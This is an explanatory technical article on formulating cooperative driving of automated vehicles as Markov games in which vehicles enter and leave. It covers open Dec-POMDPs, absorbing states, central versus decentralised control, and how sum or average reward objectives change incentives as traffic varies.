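# Cooperative driving as a Markov game with vehicles that enter and leave

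## What is cooperative driving, and in what sense is it a game?

In cooperative driving, several vehicles on the same stretch of road choose their speeds and lanes jointly, instead of each reacting to what the others have just done. Traffic engineers hope this will reduce congestion and collisions. The subject draws on control theory, game theory and machine learning. Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, reviewed about 400 publications on vehicles that share information and found that testing still relies mainly on simulation, curated benchmarks and offline protocols.

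In a typical scene, vehicles enter a multi-lane road at the left end and leave it at the right. One car has to turn left at the end of the road, so it must reach the left-hand lane before then. The car beside it is going straight on and would rather not slow down. Ordinary drivers around them may brake or change lanes without notice. *Hybrid Differential Reward* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a road of this kind.

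A connected automated vehicle (CAV) drives itself, exchanges data with others, and follows the decisions of the method under study. A human-driven vehicle (HDV) shares the road but is not controlled by the method. In simulation, HDVs usually follow a car-following rule, which sets a vehicle's speed from the gap to the vehicle ahead. V2X ("vehicle-to-everything") is radio communication between a vehicle and other vehicles or roadside equipment. It can carry raw sensor data, a list of objects a vehicle has recognised, or the vehicle's next intended action. This can alert a car to hazards its own sensors miss, such as one hidden behind a lorry. The coordination zone is the stretch of road where one method controls all the CAVs together.

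### Why researchers turned from optimal control to games

Engineers used optimal control to handle such scenes before anyone trained a neural network on them. One writes down the equations of motion, an objective such as travel time plus energy, and constraints such as a minimum gap, then solves for the trajectory that minimizes the objective. *Decentralized Optimal Merging Control for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2018) does this for a merge, one vehicle at a time. The first CAV has no vehicle ahead of it, so the safety constraint doesn't apply to it. Its trajectory is then a known function of time, which enters the second CAV's problem as a constraint, and the same step is repeated for each CAV back through the queue.

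Xiao, Cassandras and Belta (2020), in *Decentralized Optimal Control in Multi-lane Merging for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, report that the computation needed for an explicit solution makes it hard to extend the method directly from single-lane to multi-lane roads. They instead gave each CAV its own smaller problem and added barrier functions, which are mathematical conditions that keep a vehicle inside its safe region. In their simulations, the CAVs took less time and used less energy than human-driven traffic, with every constraint guaranteed to hold. A neural network trained by trial and error does not come with that guarantee.

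Model predictive control (MPC), a closely related method, solves the optimal control problem over a short horizon, applies only the first step of the solution, then measures again and re-solves. Researchers have used it to coordinate platoons, among other things. Hua, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles Control*, argue that conventional optimisation in general often depends on a precise model of the system, which may not exist, and can take too much computing for real-time use. Han and colleagues object that MPC formulations typically treat other vehicles as obstacles whose movements the controller can predict. This is reasonable for a slow lorry, but less so for a driver who closes the gap on seeing an indicator, because that driver is responding to the plan itself.

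This mutual dependence led researchers to game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide. *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic* (2026), for example, divides a vehicle's utility into a part that concerns the vehicle itself and a part that comes from its interaction with others. Researchers have applied several kinds of game to driving, including Stackelberg games, in which one player moves first and the other responds, and Bayesian games, in which the players lack some information about one another. According to Han and colleagues, the Markov game is now the mainstream choice because it covers repeated decisions, interaction and chance in one model.

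### From one vehicle to several

The Markov game is easiest to build up from the case of a single decision-maker. Yang and Wang (2020), in *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective*, define a Markov decision process (MDP) by five elements:

- a set of states s, here the positions, speeds and lanes of everything on the road
- a set of actions a, such as accelerating or changing lane
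- a transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that state s′ follows when the vehicle takes action a in state s
- a reward R, a number that scores each step
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count

The word "Markov" refers to the transition function: the next state depends on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier.

A policy, written π, is the rule that picks an action in each state, or a probability for each action. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from some step onwards:

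G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The choice of γ matters even over short periods. With ten decisions per second and γ = 0.99, a reward ten seconds away is 100 steps ahead and counts for about 37% of its full value.

The discussion below uses two averages of the return, for which Donatus, Ter and Udekwe (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, give the usual definitions. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s when the vehicle follows policy π. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return when the vehicle first takes action a, whether or not the policy would have chosen it, and follows π afterwards. Given the best possible Q-function, a vehicle can drive well by choosing the action with the highest Q in each state. Reinforcement learning looks for such policies by trial and error. One family of methods estimates Q and derives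 the policy from it, while another adjusts the policy directly, often using a critic, a network whose estimates of future return guide the policy's training.

Adding a second CAV that also learns breaks the assumptions behind single-vehicle learning, as *Multi-Agent Connected Autonomous Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Palanisamy, 2019) points out. If the first vehicle's MDP treats the second vehicle as part of the environment, the MDP's transition function keeps changing because the second vehicle's behaviour changes during training.

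A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, represents the other vehicles explicitly. All CAVs act at the same time, and their actions together form the joint action. The next state depends on the current state and the joint action. Each vehicle i has its own reward, which may depend on everyone's actions. In *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a vehicle's reward can cover collision avoidance, speed and passenger comfort, so the best action sequence for one vehicle depends on what the others do. The textbook definition fixes the number of players in advance, but the number of vehicles changes on a road with inflow and outflow.

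In most of this literature, the players are the automated vehicles, and human drivers are a source of chance in the transition function. In *Topology Enhanced MARL for Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision-Making of CAVs*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) model each human driver as having hidden intentions and a random response to the traffic. Their transition function averages over what those drivers might do.

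### What each vehicle sees, and whose reward counts

So far we have assumed that every vehicle knows the complete state, but real sensors provide much less information. In *Topology Enhanced MARL*, Han and colleagues describe each vehicle on the road with eight numbers, including its position, speed, acceleration and intention. A CAV receives only its own data and four numbers about each of at most six neighbours.

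Adding an observation function, which determines what each vehicle sees in each state, turns a Markov game into a partially observable stochastic game (POSG). Memory then becomes useful. For example, a car that has just disappeared behind a lorry is missing from the current observation but present in earlier ones. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) therefore defines a policy as a function of the vehicle's whole history of observations and actions. Policies that use only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse, but driving papers often define policies this way.

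Models also differ in whether the vehicles share a reward. In a general POSG, each vehicle has its own. If all of them share a single reward, the model is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *Dual-Interaction-Aware Cooperative Control Strategy for Alleviating Mixed Traffic Congestion* (2026) uses this approach for a fixed set of n CAVs merging at a bottleneck, where each acts on its own observation and all receive one joint reward. Palanisamy had warned that a shared reward will not fit every driving problem, since the interests of connected vehicles are often neither fully aligned nor fully opposed. The on-ramp model in *Trust-MARL* (2025) allows for both situations. It has cooperative and non-cooperative payoff tables for a merging vehicle and the vehicle that would end up behind it. In the cooperative version, the two can make a binding agreement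 beforehand about how to share a combined payoff for efficiency, comfort and lane changing.

| Model | Who chooses | Reward | Basis of each decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | one vehicle | its own | full state |
| Markov game | every CAV for itself | one per CAV | full state |
| POSG | every CAV for itself | one per CAV | own observations |
| Dec-POMDP | every CAV for itself | one for the team | own observations |
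| Multi-agent POMDP under central control | one controller | one for the team | all CAVs' observations |

Driving papers use these names loosely. In *Hybrid Differential Reward*, Han and colleagues call their model a partially observable Markov game, yet it has one joint reward, a weighted sum over the vehicles, and a central unit that gathers the observations and issues the joint action. By Amato's definitions, this model belongs in the last row of the table. The same four researchers model nearly the same road as a Dec-POMDP in *Topology Enhanced MARL*, where each CAV acts on its own observations. Hua and colleagues use "POMDP", the name of the single-agent model, for a network of vehicles that each have their own reward. It is safer to ignore the label and check whose reward the method maximises and what each decision-maker knows when it acts.

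The sense in which cooperative driving is a game depends on how the vehicles are rewarded and who sees their observations. If each vehicle has its own reward, it is a game in the everyday sense, because what is good for one vehicle may be bad for another. If the vehicles share a reward, their interests no longer conflict, but they still have to coordinate without seeing everything their partners see. If a central controller also collects every observation, this coordination problem disappears too, and mathematically there is a single player that controls all the vehicles.

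Coordination is still hard when vehicles don't share what they observe. Amato gives a formula for the number of possible policies, which grows quickly even in a small example. Suppose a CAV has nine actions, makes three decisions, and after each action observes only whether a gap is open or closed. It can have seven different observation histories (one at the start, two after the first observation, four after the second), so it has 9⁷, or 4,782,969, deterministic policies. Two such vehicles have about 23 trillion pairs of policies. In the worst case, the computation needed to solve a Dec-POMDP exactly grows doubly exponentially, so researchers in this field use approximations.

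### Two vehicles at a merge

A small example makes these ideas concrete. Two CAVs reach a merge at the same moment, vehicle A on the main road and vehicle B on the ramp. Each chooses Go or Yield. The payoff is a single number for the team:

| | B: Go | B: Yield |
|---|---|---|
| **A: Go** | −100 | 10 |
| **A: Yield** | 8 | 0 |

The vehicles crash if both go, and neither makes progress if both yield. The reward is 10 when the ramp vehicle waits and 8 when the main-road vehicle brakes, because the first is slightly better. Yang and Wang use a similar pair of cars at an intersection, but with a separate reward for each. Their game has two stable outcomes, in which one car rushes and the other yields. These are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither car gains by changing its choice alone.

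Since the example ends after one step, the Q-function of a joint action is its payoff. A central controller picks the joint action with the largest payoff, (Go, Yield). If each vehicle decides for itself and B yields with probability p, A's expected payoff is 10p − 100(1 − p) for Go and 8(1 − p) for Yield, so A should go only when p exceeds 108/118, or about 92%. B should go only when the probability that A yields exceeds about 93%. Go is therefore usually the wrong move for a vehicle that is unsure what the other will do, even though it is part of the best joint action.

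The standard answer is to train the vehicles together, an approach called centralised training with decentralised execution. The learning algorithm may use information about the whole scene, including every vehicle's observations and actions, but afterwards each vehicle drives using only its own observations. Amato notes that the idea has "never been formally defined" and counts as centralised anything that is available in training but not on the road. During training, a critic can use both vehicles' observations and actions to learn that (Go, Go) is worth −100. The critic is not needed after training, when each vehicle follows its own policy. At the merge, this training can produce a convention, such as the ramp vehicle yielding, that the vehicles can follow without exchanging messages.

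The "ramp yields" convention depends on B noticing A. Suppose B fails to notice A in a fraction e of cases and goes whenever it believes the road is clear. The convention then earns 10 − 110e on average. The opposite convention, in which A always yields and B always goes, earns 8 regardless of what B sees, so it is better once e exceeds about 1.8%. Partial observation can therefore change which policy is best, as well as make the best one harder to find. A reliable V2X message from A to B would restore the full 10.

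The same table shows a problem with parameter sharing, which means using one neural network as the policy of every vehicle. The practice is common because it lets every vehicle's experience train the same network. But if A and B give the network identical inputs, they get identical instructions, so a deterministic policy can produce only (Go, Go) or (Yield, Yield), and its best possible payoff is 0. Randomising hardly helps, because if both vehicles go with probability q, the expected payoff is 18q − 118q², which peaks at about 0.69 when q is near 8%. The network needs inputs that distinguish the vehicles. On a real road their positions and lanes usually do so, and Amato notes that designers can also add an index number for each agent to the input.

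### How joint actions multiply

With two actions each, the merge has four joint actions, and one can inspect them all. Realistic action sets are larger. In both of the models by Han and colleagues, a CAV combines one of three speed actions (accelerate, maintain, decelerate) with one of three lane actions (change left, keep lane, change right), which makes nine choices per vehicle. Since any choice of one vehicle can occur together with any choice of another, the numbers multiply:

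| CAVs in the zone | Joint actions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 81 |
| 4 | 6,561 |
| 8 | 43,046,721 |

A controller that scored every joint action for eight vehicles ten times a second would need about 430 million evaluations per second, even without looking one step ahead. If each vehicle could rank its own nine actions separately, each decision would need only 72 scores. But in the merge, the score of Go depends on what the other vehicle does, so the actions cannot simply be ranked separately. Much of the work on algorithms for cooperative driving tries to get close to the smaller calculation while preserving this dependence. The number of joint actions also changes with traffic, increasing ninefold when a CAV enters the coordination zone and falling to a ninth when one leaves.

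## How is traffic written as a Markov game when vehicles enter and leave?

The textbook Markov game starts with a fixed list of players. In *Hybrid Differential Reward* (November 2025), Han and colleagues let the list change by giving a time index to the set of players and to the set of joint actions. Their game is the tuple

G = ⟨{N_t}, S, {A_t}, P, R, Ω, O, γ⟩

with these parts:

- N_t is the active set, the CAVs in the coordination zone at step t. HDVs are never members, however much they affect the traffic.
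- S is the set of global states. A state contains complete information about every vehicle, human-driven or not, and about the road.
- A_t is the joint action space, the product of the action sets of all CAVs in N_t. Each of its elements gives one action to every CAV now in the zone.
- P(s′ | s, a_t) is the transition function. It covers the motion of the vehicles, the random behaviour of HDVs, and random entry and exit.
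- R(s, a_t) is the joint reward, one number for the whole group.
- Ω is the set of possible observations, and O(s, i) is the observation that CAV i receives in state s.
- γ is the discount factor.

With nine actions per CAV, A_t has 9 to the power |N_t| elements, where |N_t| is the number of active CAVs. Some CAVs have fewer useful actions. A car in the leftmost lane, for example, cannot change left, so it has only six. *TANDEM* (Saleh Abadi, Eck and colleagues, 2026) handles such cases with an availability map, a function from the state to the actions an agent can take. It also includes the available actions in each agent's observation, so that the agent's policy can choose among them. Han and colleagues keep all nine actions in every state.

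### Three steps on a short road

Take a 250-metre road with ten decisions per second, as in *Hybrid Differential Reward*. At step 0, CAV 1 is 247.65 metres along and travelling at 12 m/s, CAV 2 is halfway down the road, and CAV 3 is about to enter. If CAV 1 holds its speed, the game develops like this:

| Step | Active set | Joint actions | Change before the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {1, 2} | 9² = 81 | CAV 3 enters |
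| 1 | {1, 2, 3} | 9³ = 729 | CAV 1 reaches 250.05 m and leaves |
| 2 | {2, 3} | 9² = 81 | |

The joint action spaces at steps 0 and 2 are the same size but share no elements, since one contains instructions for CAVs 1 and 2 and the other for CAVs 2 and 3. An algorithm that only numbered the joint actions from 1 to 81 would not distinguish the two spaces.

The two changes in the table have different causes. Had CAV 1 braked at 3.5 m/s² during both steps, it would have reached only 249.98 metres, and step 2 would have had 729 joint actions instead of 81. CAV 3 would have entered either way. A formula can keep the two causes apart:

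N_{t+1} = (N_t \ E_{t+1}) ∪ B_{t+1}

Here E_{t+1} contains the CAVs that leave before step t+1, and B_{t+1} contains those that arrive. Exits result from how the vehicles drive. A CAV leaves when its position passes the end of the zone, or when the simulator removes it after a crash. Arrivals come from upstream traffic, which the CAVs in the zone do not control, although a CAV moving very slowly just inside the entrance can keep the next vehicle out.

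Driving also affects the size of the game, because a policy that keeps traffic moving gets vehicles out of the zone sooner and so has fewer to coordinate. The average number of vehicles in the zone equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average stay (Little's law, from queueing theory). Suppose one CAV arrives every four seconds. At 10 m/s it needs 25 seconds to cover the 250 metres, so the zone holds 6.25 CAVs on average. At 25 m/s it needs only 10 seconds, and the average falls to 2.5.

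In *Topology Enhanced MARL*, Han and colleagues draw the next set of active vehicles from its own distribution, N_{t+1} ~ F_flow(N_t), and draw the next state separately from P. Taken literally, this means that a vehicle's position doesn't affect whether it leaves. The two draws can also contradict each other, for example when the state puts CAV 1 beyond the end of the road while the active set still includes it. A simulator avoids this by removing vehicles as they pass the end. The mathematical model has to draw the state and the set together to match the simulator.

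### Earlier models of changing teams

Jonathan Cohen, Jilles Dibangoye and Abdel-Illah Mouaddib had already written down such a joint draw in *Open Decentralized POMDPs* (2017). As Saleh Abadi and colleagues restate it, their open Dec-POMDP is the tuple

⟨N, I, S, A, O, φ, r, b₀, T⟩

N is a pool of n agents, and I is the collection of coalitions, meaning the subsets of the pool that may operate together. S, A and O contain the states, actions and observations, r is the shared reward, and T is the number of steps. The starting distribution b₀ draws a state and a coalition together. The dynamics function is

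φ(s′, o′, I′ | a, s, I)

The function φ gives the probability of the next state s′, the next observations o′ and the next coalition I′, given the current state s, coalition I and joint action a. On the short road, φ can assign zero probability to any outcome in which CAV 1 is at 250.05 metres and still belongs to the coalition.

Saleh Abadi and colleagues add the restriction that no agent has a "leave" action, so an agent exits only when its state forces it to. Their example is a firefighter who runs out of suppressant, but the rule also suits a car that reaches the end of a road. The earlier model in *Individual Planning in Open and Typed Agent Systems* (2016) let agents leave and return but allowed no new ones to join. One-way traffic is nearly the opposite, since new vehicles keep arriving and those that leave do not return.

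In some models, the planner also chooses the team. In the Team-POMDP from *Power Indices for Team Reformation Planning Under Uncertainty* (Cohen and Mouaddib, 2019), the planner selects the next team after the transition function produces the next state and observations. The planning algorithm ranks candidate teams with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. On a road, choosing the team would correspond to deciding which vehicles to admit, perhaps with a signal on the ramp. In both games by Han and colleagues, the controller has to work with whichever vehicles arrive.

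Rahman, Höpner and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning*, introduced open stochastic Bayesian games for a single learning agent among others that come and go. Each other agent has a type, which is a behaviour rule that the learner cannot observe and that stays the same from entry to exit. The transition function gives a joint distribution over the next state, the next set of agents and their types. One motivating example is an autonomous car whose best way of driving depends on how many vehicles are nearby and how they drive. The model assumes that the learner sees the full state apart from the types. Because it has only one learner, it describes one CAV among human drivers better than a team of CAVs.

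Their notation for joint actions is also useful for teams. A joint action is a set of agent-action pairs in which no agent appears with two different actions. The pair (1, accelerate) differs from (3, accelerate), which resolves the confusion between steps 0 and 2. With a pool of three CAVs and nine actions each, there is one joint action for the empty road, 27 with one CAV present, 243 with two and 729 with three. The total is 1,000, or 10³, as if each CAV had a tenth action called "absent".

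Peng, Li and colleagues brought a changing active set to traffic simulation in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization* (2021). They controlled every vehicle in scenes such as a roundabout and a tollgate, sometimes more than 40 at once. They distinguish the environment's episode, which lasts the whole simulation, from each agent's episode, which lasts from that vehicle's entry to its exit. In the three-step example, the environment's episode covers steps 0 to 2, CAV 1's covers steps 0 and 1, and CAV 3's covers steps 1 and 2. Peng and colleagues call their model a set of Dec-POMDPs, but each vehicle has its own reward, so in the terms of the previous section it is a partially observable stochastic game.

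### What the state must contain

The next state may depend only on the present state and joint action, so the state has to include any past fact that would help to predict the next one. Position, speed and lane are candidates, and so is intention, because two cars at the same place and speed will soon behave differently if only one of them has to reach the left-hand lane. In the simulations for *Hybrid Differential Reward*, each new vehicle receives an intention to turn left, go straight or turn right, each with probability one third.

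The state may also need to include some history. Han and colleagues penalise frequent lane changes with a reward term that shrinks as the time since a vehicle's last change increases. This penalty cannot be computed from positions and speeds alone, so the state needs a timer for each CAV. If the model of human drivers includes a delayed reaction, the state must also include those drivers' recent observations.

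Whatever governs arrivals belongs in the state too. One of the traffic settings in *Topology Enhanced MARL* has 600 vehicles per hour in each of three lanes. If half of them are CAVs, one CAV arrives every four seconds, or every 40 decision steps, on average. How much the state must record depends on how these arrivals come about:

- If a CAV arrives with probability 1/40 at every step, whatever happened before, the state needs to record nothing.
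- If a CAV arrives exactly every 40 steps, the state needs a clock. After 39 steps without an arrival, the next one is certain.
- If a traffic light upstream releases cars in bunches, the state needs the phase of the light and the number of cars waiting at it.
- If the simulator holds back a vehicle because the entrance is blocked, the state needs the queue outside the zone.

The CAVs do not have to observe any of this. The state is what the simulator needs to generate the next step, and an observation may contain only a small part of it. But a CAV that cannot see the traffic light may benefit from remembering when the last bunch of vehicles arrived.

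### Averaging over what human drivers might do

A CAV that plans a lane change does not know what the human drivers around it will do in the same instant. *Topology Enhanced MARL* derives a transition function that takes this into account. Let a be the joint action of the CAVs and u the joint action of the HDVs. Once both are known, the laws of motion determine the next state, so the function T(s′ | s, a, u) puts all its probability on a single s′. Each driver j in the set of HDVs, H_t, has a hidden variable z_j, such as an intention or a reaction time, and chooses action u_j with probability π_j(u_j | s, z_j). If the drivers choose independently, the probability of u is the product of these terms. Weighting T by that probability and adding up over all possible u gives

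P(s′ | s, a) = ∫ T(s′ | s, a, u) ∏_{j ∈ H_t} π_j(u_j | s, z_j) du

When the drivers have only a few possible actions, the integral is a sum. Suppose two HDVs each brake independently with probability 0.2 and otherwise hold their speed. Both brake with probability 0.04, exactly one brakes with probability 0.32, and neither brakes with probability 0.64. If a lane change is safe only when neither brakes, it is safe 64% of the time.

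*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) lists independence among the assumptions a designer must choose when modelling several agents. Independence is plausible within a tenth of a second, because a driver cannot react that quickly to someone else's brake lights. By the time the driver reacts, some steps later, the braking is part of the state. But if two drivers spot the same ambulance, their actions are correlated, and multiplying their separate action probabilities gives the wrong joint probability unless the state includes the ambulance.

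The hidden variables appear on the right-hand side of the formula but not on the left. The formula is complete if the state contains them, and Han and colleagues do include driving intentions in the description of each vehicle. Averaging over the hidden variables afresh at each step gives the wrong probabilities when those variables persist. Suppose half of all drivers are polite and let a merging car in with probability 0.9 at each step, while the rest do so with probability 0.1. The chance that a random driver yields twice in a row is (0.81 + 0.01)/2, or 41%, but averaging afresh gives 50% at each step and so 25% for both. Averaging also loses the information, which a CAV could use, that a driver who has yielded once has an 82% chance of yielding again.

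New vehicles are also missing from the formula, because no choice by the drivers already present can create one. If b stands for the vehicles that arrive during the step, and q(b | s) for the probability of that arrival, the full transition function is

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b q(b | s) ∫ T(s′ | s, a, u, b) ∏_{j ∈ H_t} π_j(u_j | s, z_j) du

This replaces the separate distribution F_flow and lets arrivals depend on the state, so a blocked entrance can keep a vehicle out.

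If the state includes the mix of traffic, P is one fixed function that takes different values in different states, although Han and colleagues describe the transition probabilities as constantly shifting with that mix. P would change over time only if the drivers' own rules changed, and in their simulations the HDVs follow established car-following and lane-changing rules with some randomness added. The simulator draws the drivers' actions and the arrivals at random, and each step provides one sample of the next state, so the learning algorithms never have to evaluate the integral.

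### The same game with a fixed list of players

If the number of CAVs has a known maximum, an ordinary Markov game can represent the open one. The device is the absorbing state, a dummy state for an agent that is no longer present. Cohen, Teng and colleagues (2021), in *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, set out its two conditions: an agent that enters the dummy state stays there until the episode ends, and its actions no longer affect anything. (The first author is Andrew Cohen, not the Jonathan Cohen of the open Dec-POMDP.)

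Suppose that at most n CAVs take part in an episode. Keep all n as players from beginning to end, and make the active set N part of the state. Then define the new game as follows:

- An active CAV receives its normal observation, and an absent one receives a dummy symbol.
- Every player submits one of its nine actions at every step.
- The next state and the next active set follow the probabilities of the open game, using only the actions of the vehicles in N.
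- The reward is that of the open game, again using only those actions.

The two games are equivalent. Any policy for the open game can be used in the other game by letting absent players act arbitrarily. Both games start with the same probabilities. If all histories up to step t have the same probabilities in both games, the active vehicles also choose their actions with the same probabilities. The actions of absent players have no effect, so the probabilities also match at step t+1 and, by induction, at every later step. The expected return is therefore the same, and a policy that is best in one game is best in the other.

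A vehicle that has not yet arrived needs a waiting state that it leaves on entry, because it could never leave an absorbing state. While waiting, it could count its dummy symbols and so learn how long the simulation had been running when it entered. But in the open Dec-POMDP, as Saleh Abadi and colleagues describe it, an absent agent adds nothing to its history. For the two games to match exactly, either the policies must ignore the dummy symbols or the vehicles in the open game must have a clock.

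This rewriting always works for the open Dec-POMDP, which by definition has a finite pool of agents. The open model is a more compact description. In the three-step example, the rewritten game has 729 joint actions at every step. At steps 0 and 2, these fall into 81 groups of nine, and the joint actions within each group differ only in the action assigned to the absent CAV.

The waste grows in continuous traffic. If a CAV arrives every four seconds and drives at 10 m/s, 900 take part in an hour, but only about six are in the zone at any time. A designer can reduce the number of players by reusing slots, so that an arriving CAV takes the place of one that has left. The maximum is then the number of vehicles that can be present at once, but the algorithm has to erase the previous occupant's history. Even this maximum can be far above the usual number. If a stationary car takes up 7.5 metres,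 including the gap in front of it, a 250-metre road with four lanes has room for 132 cars, so 126 slots are empty when six CAVs are in the zone.

Cohen and colleagues point out that a central critic with a fixed input layer needs room for the maximum number of agents, and that the training system has to store and transmit dummy data for the absent ones. The dummy observation must also differ from every real one. A row of zeros would be a poor choice if it could also describe a car standing at the start of lane 0. They argue that dummy states also slow learning, though this depends on how a network processes them.

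Cohen and colleagues note that when no maximum is known, the designer has to pick an arbitrarily large number. If more CAVs arrive than there are slots, the surplus vehicles must wait outside or drive without control, in effect as HDVs. This need not happen on a single road of known length, because the space on the road sets a limit. It becomes a problem when a designer trains a policy on one road and then uses it on a longer one, or gives every vehicle a permanent identity in traffic that keeps arriving.

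In *PLATO*, Saleh Abadi, Soh and colleagues (2026) set no maximum number of agents, though the number is finite at every step. They define a generator, a rule that rebuilds the game whenever agents or tasks appear or disappear. When an agent leaves, for example, the rule deletes its part of the state and its reward function. They tested this on simulated wildfires, where firefighters at fixed positions choose which fire to fight, so it is still unclear how well it would work for cars that have to avoid one another.

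### One controller or many

The tuple at the start of this section does not settle who makes the decisions. The central unit in *Hybrid Differential Reward* follows a joint policy π(a_t | o_t), where o_t contains what every active CAV observes. In *Topology Enhanced MARL*, which has almost the same tuple but lets each CAV decide alone, the joint policy is a product of individual ones:

π(a_t | o_t) = ∏_{i ∈ N_t} π_i(a_i | o_i)

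The product rules out some useful behaviour. Suppose CAV 2 sees a broken-down car that CAV 3, further back, cannot. A central controller can slow CAV 3 at the next decision. If each vehicle decides alone, CAV 3 starts to brake only when it sees the traffic ahead slow down or a V2X message reaches it.

Vehicles that decide alone may not know who the other players are. Kakarlapudi, Anil and colleagues point out that an agent in an open system has to work out whether its peers are present before it can predict what they will do. A CAV that observes at most six neighbours cannot tell from one observation whether the zone contains seven CAVs or more, whereas a central controller has a list of all the CAVs in the zone. Finding the best policies is also hard. The problem is NEXP-complete, which rules out any efficient general algorithm, so *Monte-Carlo Search for an Equilibrium in Dec-POMDPs*, by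 You, Thomas and colleagues, looks for a Nash equilibrium instead.

The central controller's advantage depends on the radio link. Cohen and colleagues object that a joint policy essentially presumes perfect communication, because it needs every agent's observation at once. At ten decisions per second, observations must reach the controller and instructions must return within a tenth of a second. A CAV whose message is lost needs its own fallback rule. If communication were perfect and instantaneous, the distinction between central and decentralized control would disappear, because every CAV could receive all the observations and compute the central policy itself.

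This makes the experiments in *Hybrid Differential Reward* harder to interpret. The paper's model specifies a central policy, but three of the four algorithms it tests, QMIX, MAPPO and MADDPG, normally produce policies that each vehicle can follow using its own observations. The fourth, Monte Carlo tree search, ran with a fixed number of agents, so no vehicles entered or left during that test.

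## What should be maximised when the number of vehicles changes?

With a fixed team, it makes no difference whether a designer adds up the vehicles' rewards or averages them, because the sum is always the same multiple of the average. On a road with inflow and outflow, that multiple is the number of active vehicles. It changes from step to step, so the two objectives can favour different driving. A third possibility is to give each vehicle an objective of its own, covering only its stay in the coordination zone. If r_{i,t} is the reward of vehicle i at step t, the three objectives are the expected values of

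- the sum: Σ_t γ^t Σ_{i ∈ N_t} r_{i,t}
- the average: Σ_t γ^t (1/|N_t|) Σ_{i ∈ N_t} r_{i,t}
- vehicle i's own return: Σ_{t=k_i}^{m_i} γ^{t−k_i} r_{i,t}

Here k_i is the step at which vehicle i enters and m_i is its last step in the zone. An empty road contributes nothing.

### How arrivals and departures change the score

Let the reward be normalised speed, meaning speed divided by top speed, and put two vehicles on the road at 0.9 and 0.3.

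| | Both present | Slow vehicle gone | Fast vehicle gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Fast vehicle's own reward | 0.9 | 0.9 | none |

When the slow vehicle leaves, the fast one drives as before, yet the sum falls from 1.2 to 0.9 and the average rises from 0.6 to 0.9. A slow vehicle's arrival has the opposite effects. In *Hybrid Differential Reward*, Han and colleagues let vehicles enter at 8 to 12 m/s on a road with a top speed of 30 m/s, so a typical newcomer scores about 0.33. If five vehicles each score 0.9, the newcomer raises the sum from 4.5 to 4.83 and lowers the average from 0.9 to 0.81.

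Driving affects when vehicles leave, so these jumps create incentives. They would only add noise if driving had no influence on who is present. Under the average, losing a slow vehicle early raises the total reward, even if the simulator removes it because it crashed. In the example, losing it 100 steps early adds 0.3 × 100 = 30 to the undiscounted total, and a crash penalty has to outweigh that. Under the sum, keeping any vehicle whose reward is positive raises the total.

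Summing rewards also makes scores from different traffic levels hard to compare. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination for Connected and Automated Vehicles at Non-signalized Intersections*, trained eight CAVs with a reward that adds up their normalised speeds and subtracts penalties for crawling and collisions. When they doubled the traffic from 150 to 300 vehicles per hour per lane and retrained, the reward per episode was higher, even though average speed fell from 13.52 to 12.61 m/s and collisions in the evaluation rose from none to four. Guo and colleagues explain that more vehicles at high speed collect more reward.

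The objective in a paper's problem statement may also differ from the reward its algorithms receive. Han and colleagues state their objective as a discounted sum over the vehicles present, but the reward they construct averages some terms over the CAVs, adds the mean speed of all traffic, and sums the safety penalties over every vehicle in the zone. With their weights, the maximum penalty for a lane change is 0.9 divided by the number of CAVs, which is 0.45 with two CAVs and 0.11 with eight. The maximum penalty for a near-collision is 2 in both cases, so it is about 4 times the lane-change penalty with two CAVs and about 18 times with eight, although nobody chose to make the trade-off depend on traffic.

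### Incentives to linger or to hurry

A speed reward summed over a vehicle's whole crossing of a fixed zone gives it no incentive to drive fast. Suppose the zone is 250 metres long, with ten steps per second and a top speed of 30 m/s. A vehicle at 25 m/s needs 100 steps and earns 25/30 at each, or about 83.3 in total. At 10 m/s it needs 250 steps and earns 10/30 at each, which is also about 83.3. The totals agree because each metre earns a third of a point at any speed, so the reward only adds up distance.

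Likewise, without discounting, the sum objective for the whole traffic is the total distance all vehicles drive, divided by three. If every arriving vehicle gets through, this total is the same however long the journeys take. It changes only when vehicles crash, wait outside the entrance, or are still on the road when the episode ends.

Discounting breaks the tie, because a fast vehicle collects its points sooner:

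| γ | Total at 25 m/s | Total at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| 0.999 | 79.3 | 73.8 |
| 0.996 | 68.8 | 52.7 |
| 0.99 | 52.8 | 30.6 |

Han and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.996, which gives the faster vehicle an advantage of about 30%. At 0.999 the advantage is under 8%. Raising γ to make the vehicles plan further ahead therefore also weakens the incentive to drive faster.

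A constant reward per step can make slow driving more rewarding than fast driving. If a vehicle gets an extra 0.1 for every step without a crash, then without discounting it earns 93.3 at 25 m/s and 108.3 at 10 m/s. With γ = 0.996, the faster speed still earns more unless the bonus exceeds about 0.21 per step. Guo and colleagues remark that, in practice, positive rewards lead agents to take more time steps to collect more reward, while negative rewards push them to finish quickly. The figures above are consistent with this, but a positive reward proportional to speed favours neither fast nor slow driving without discounting.

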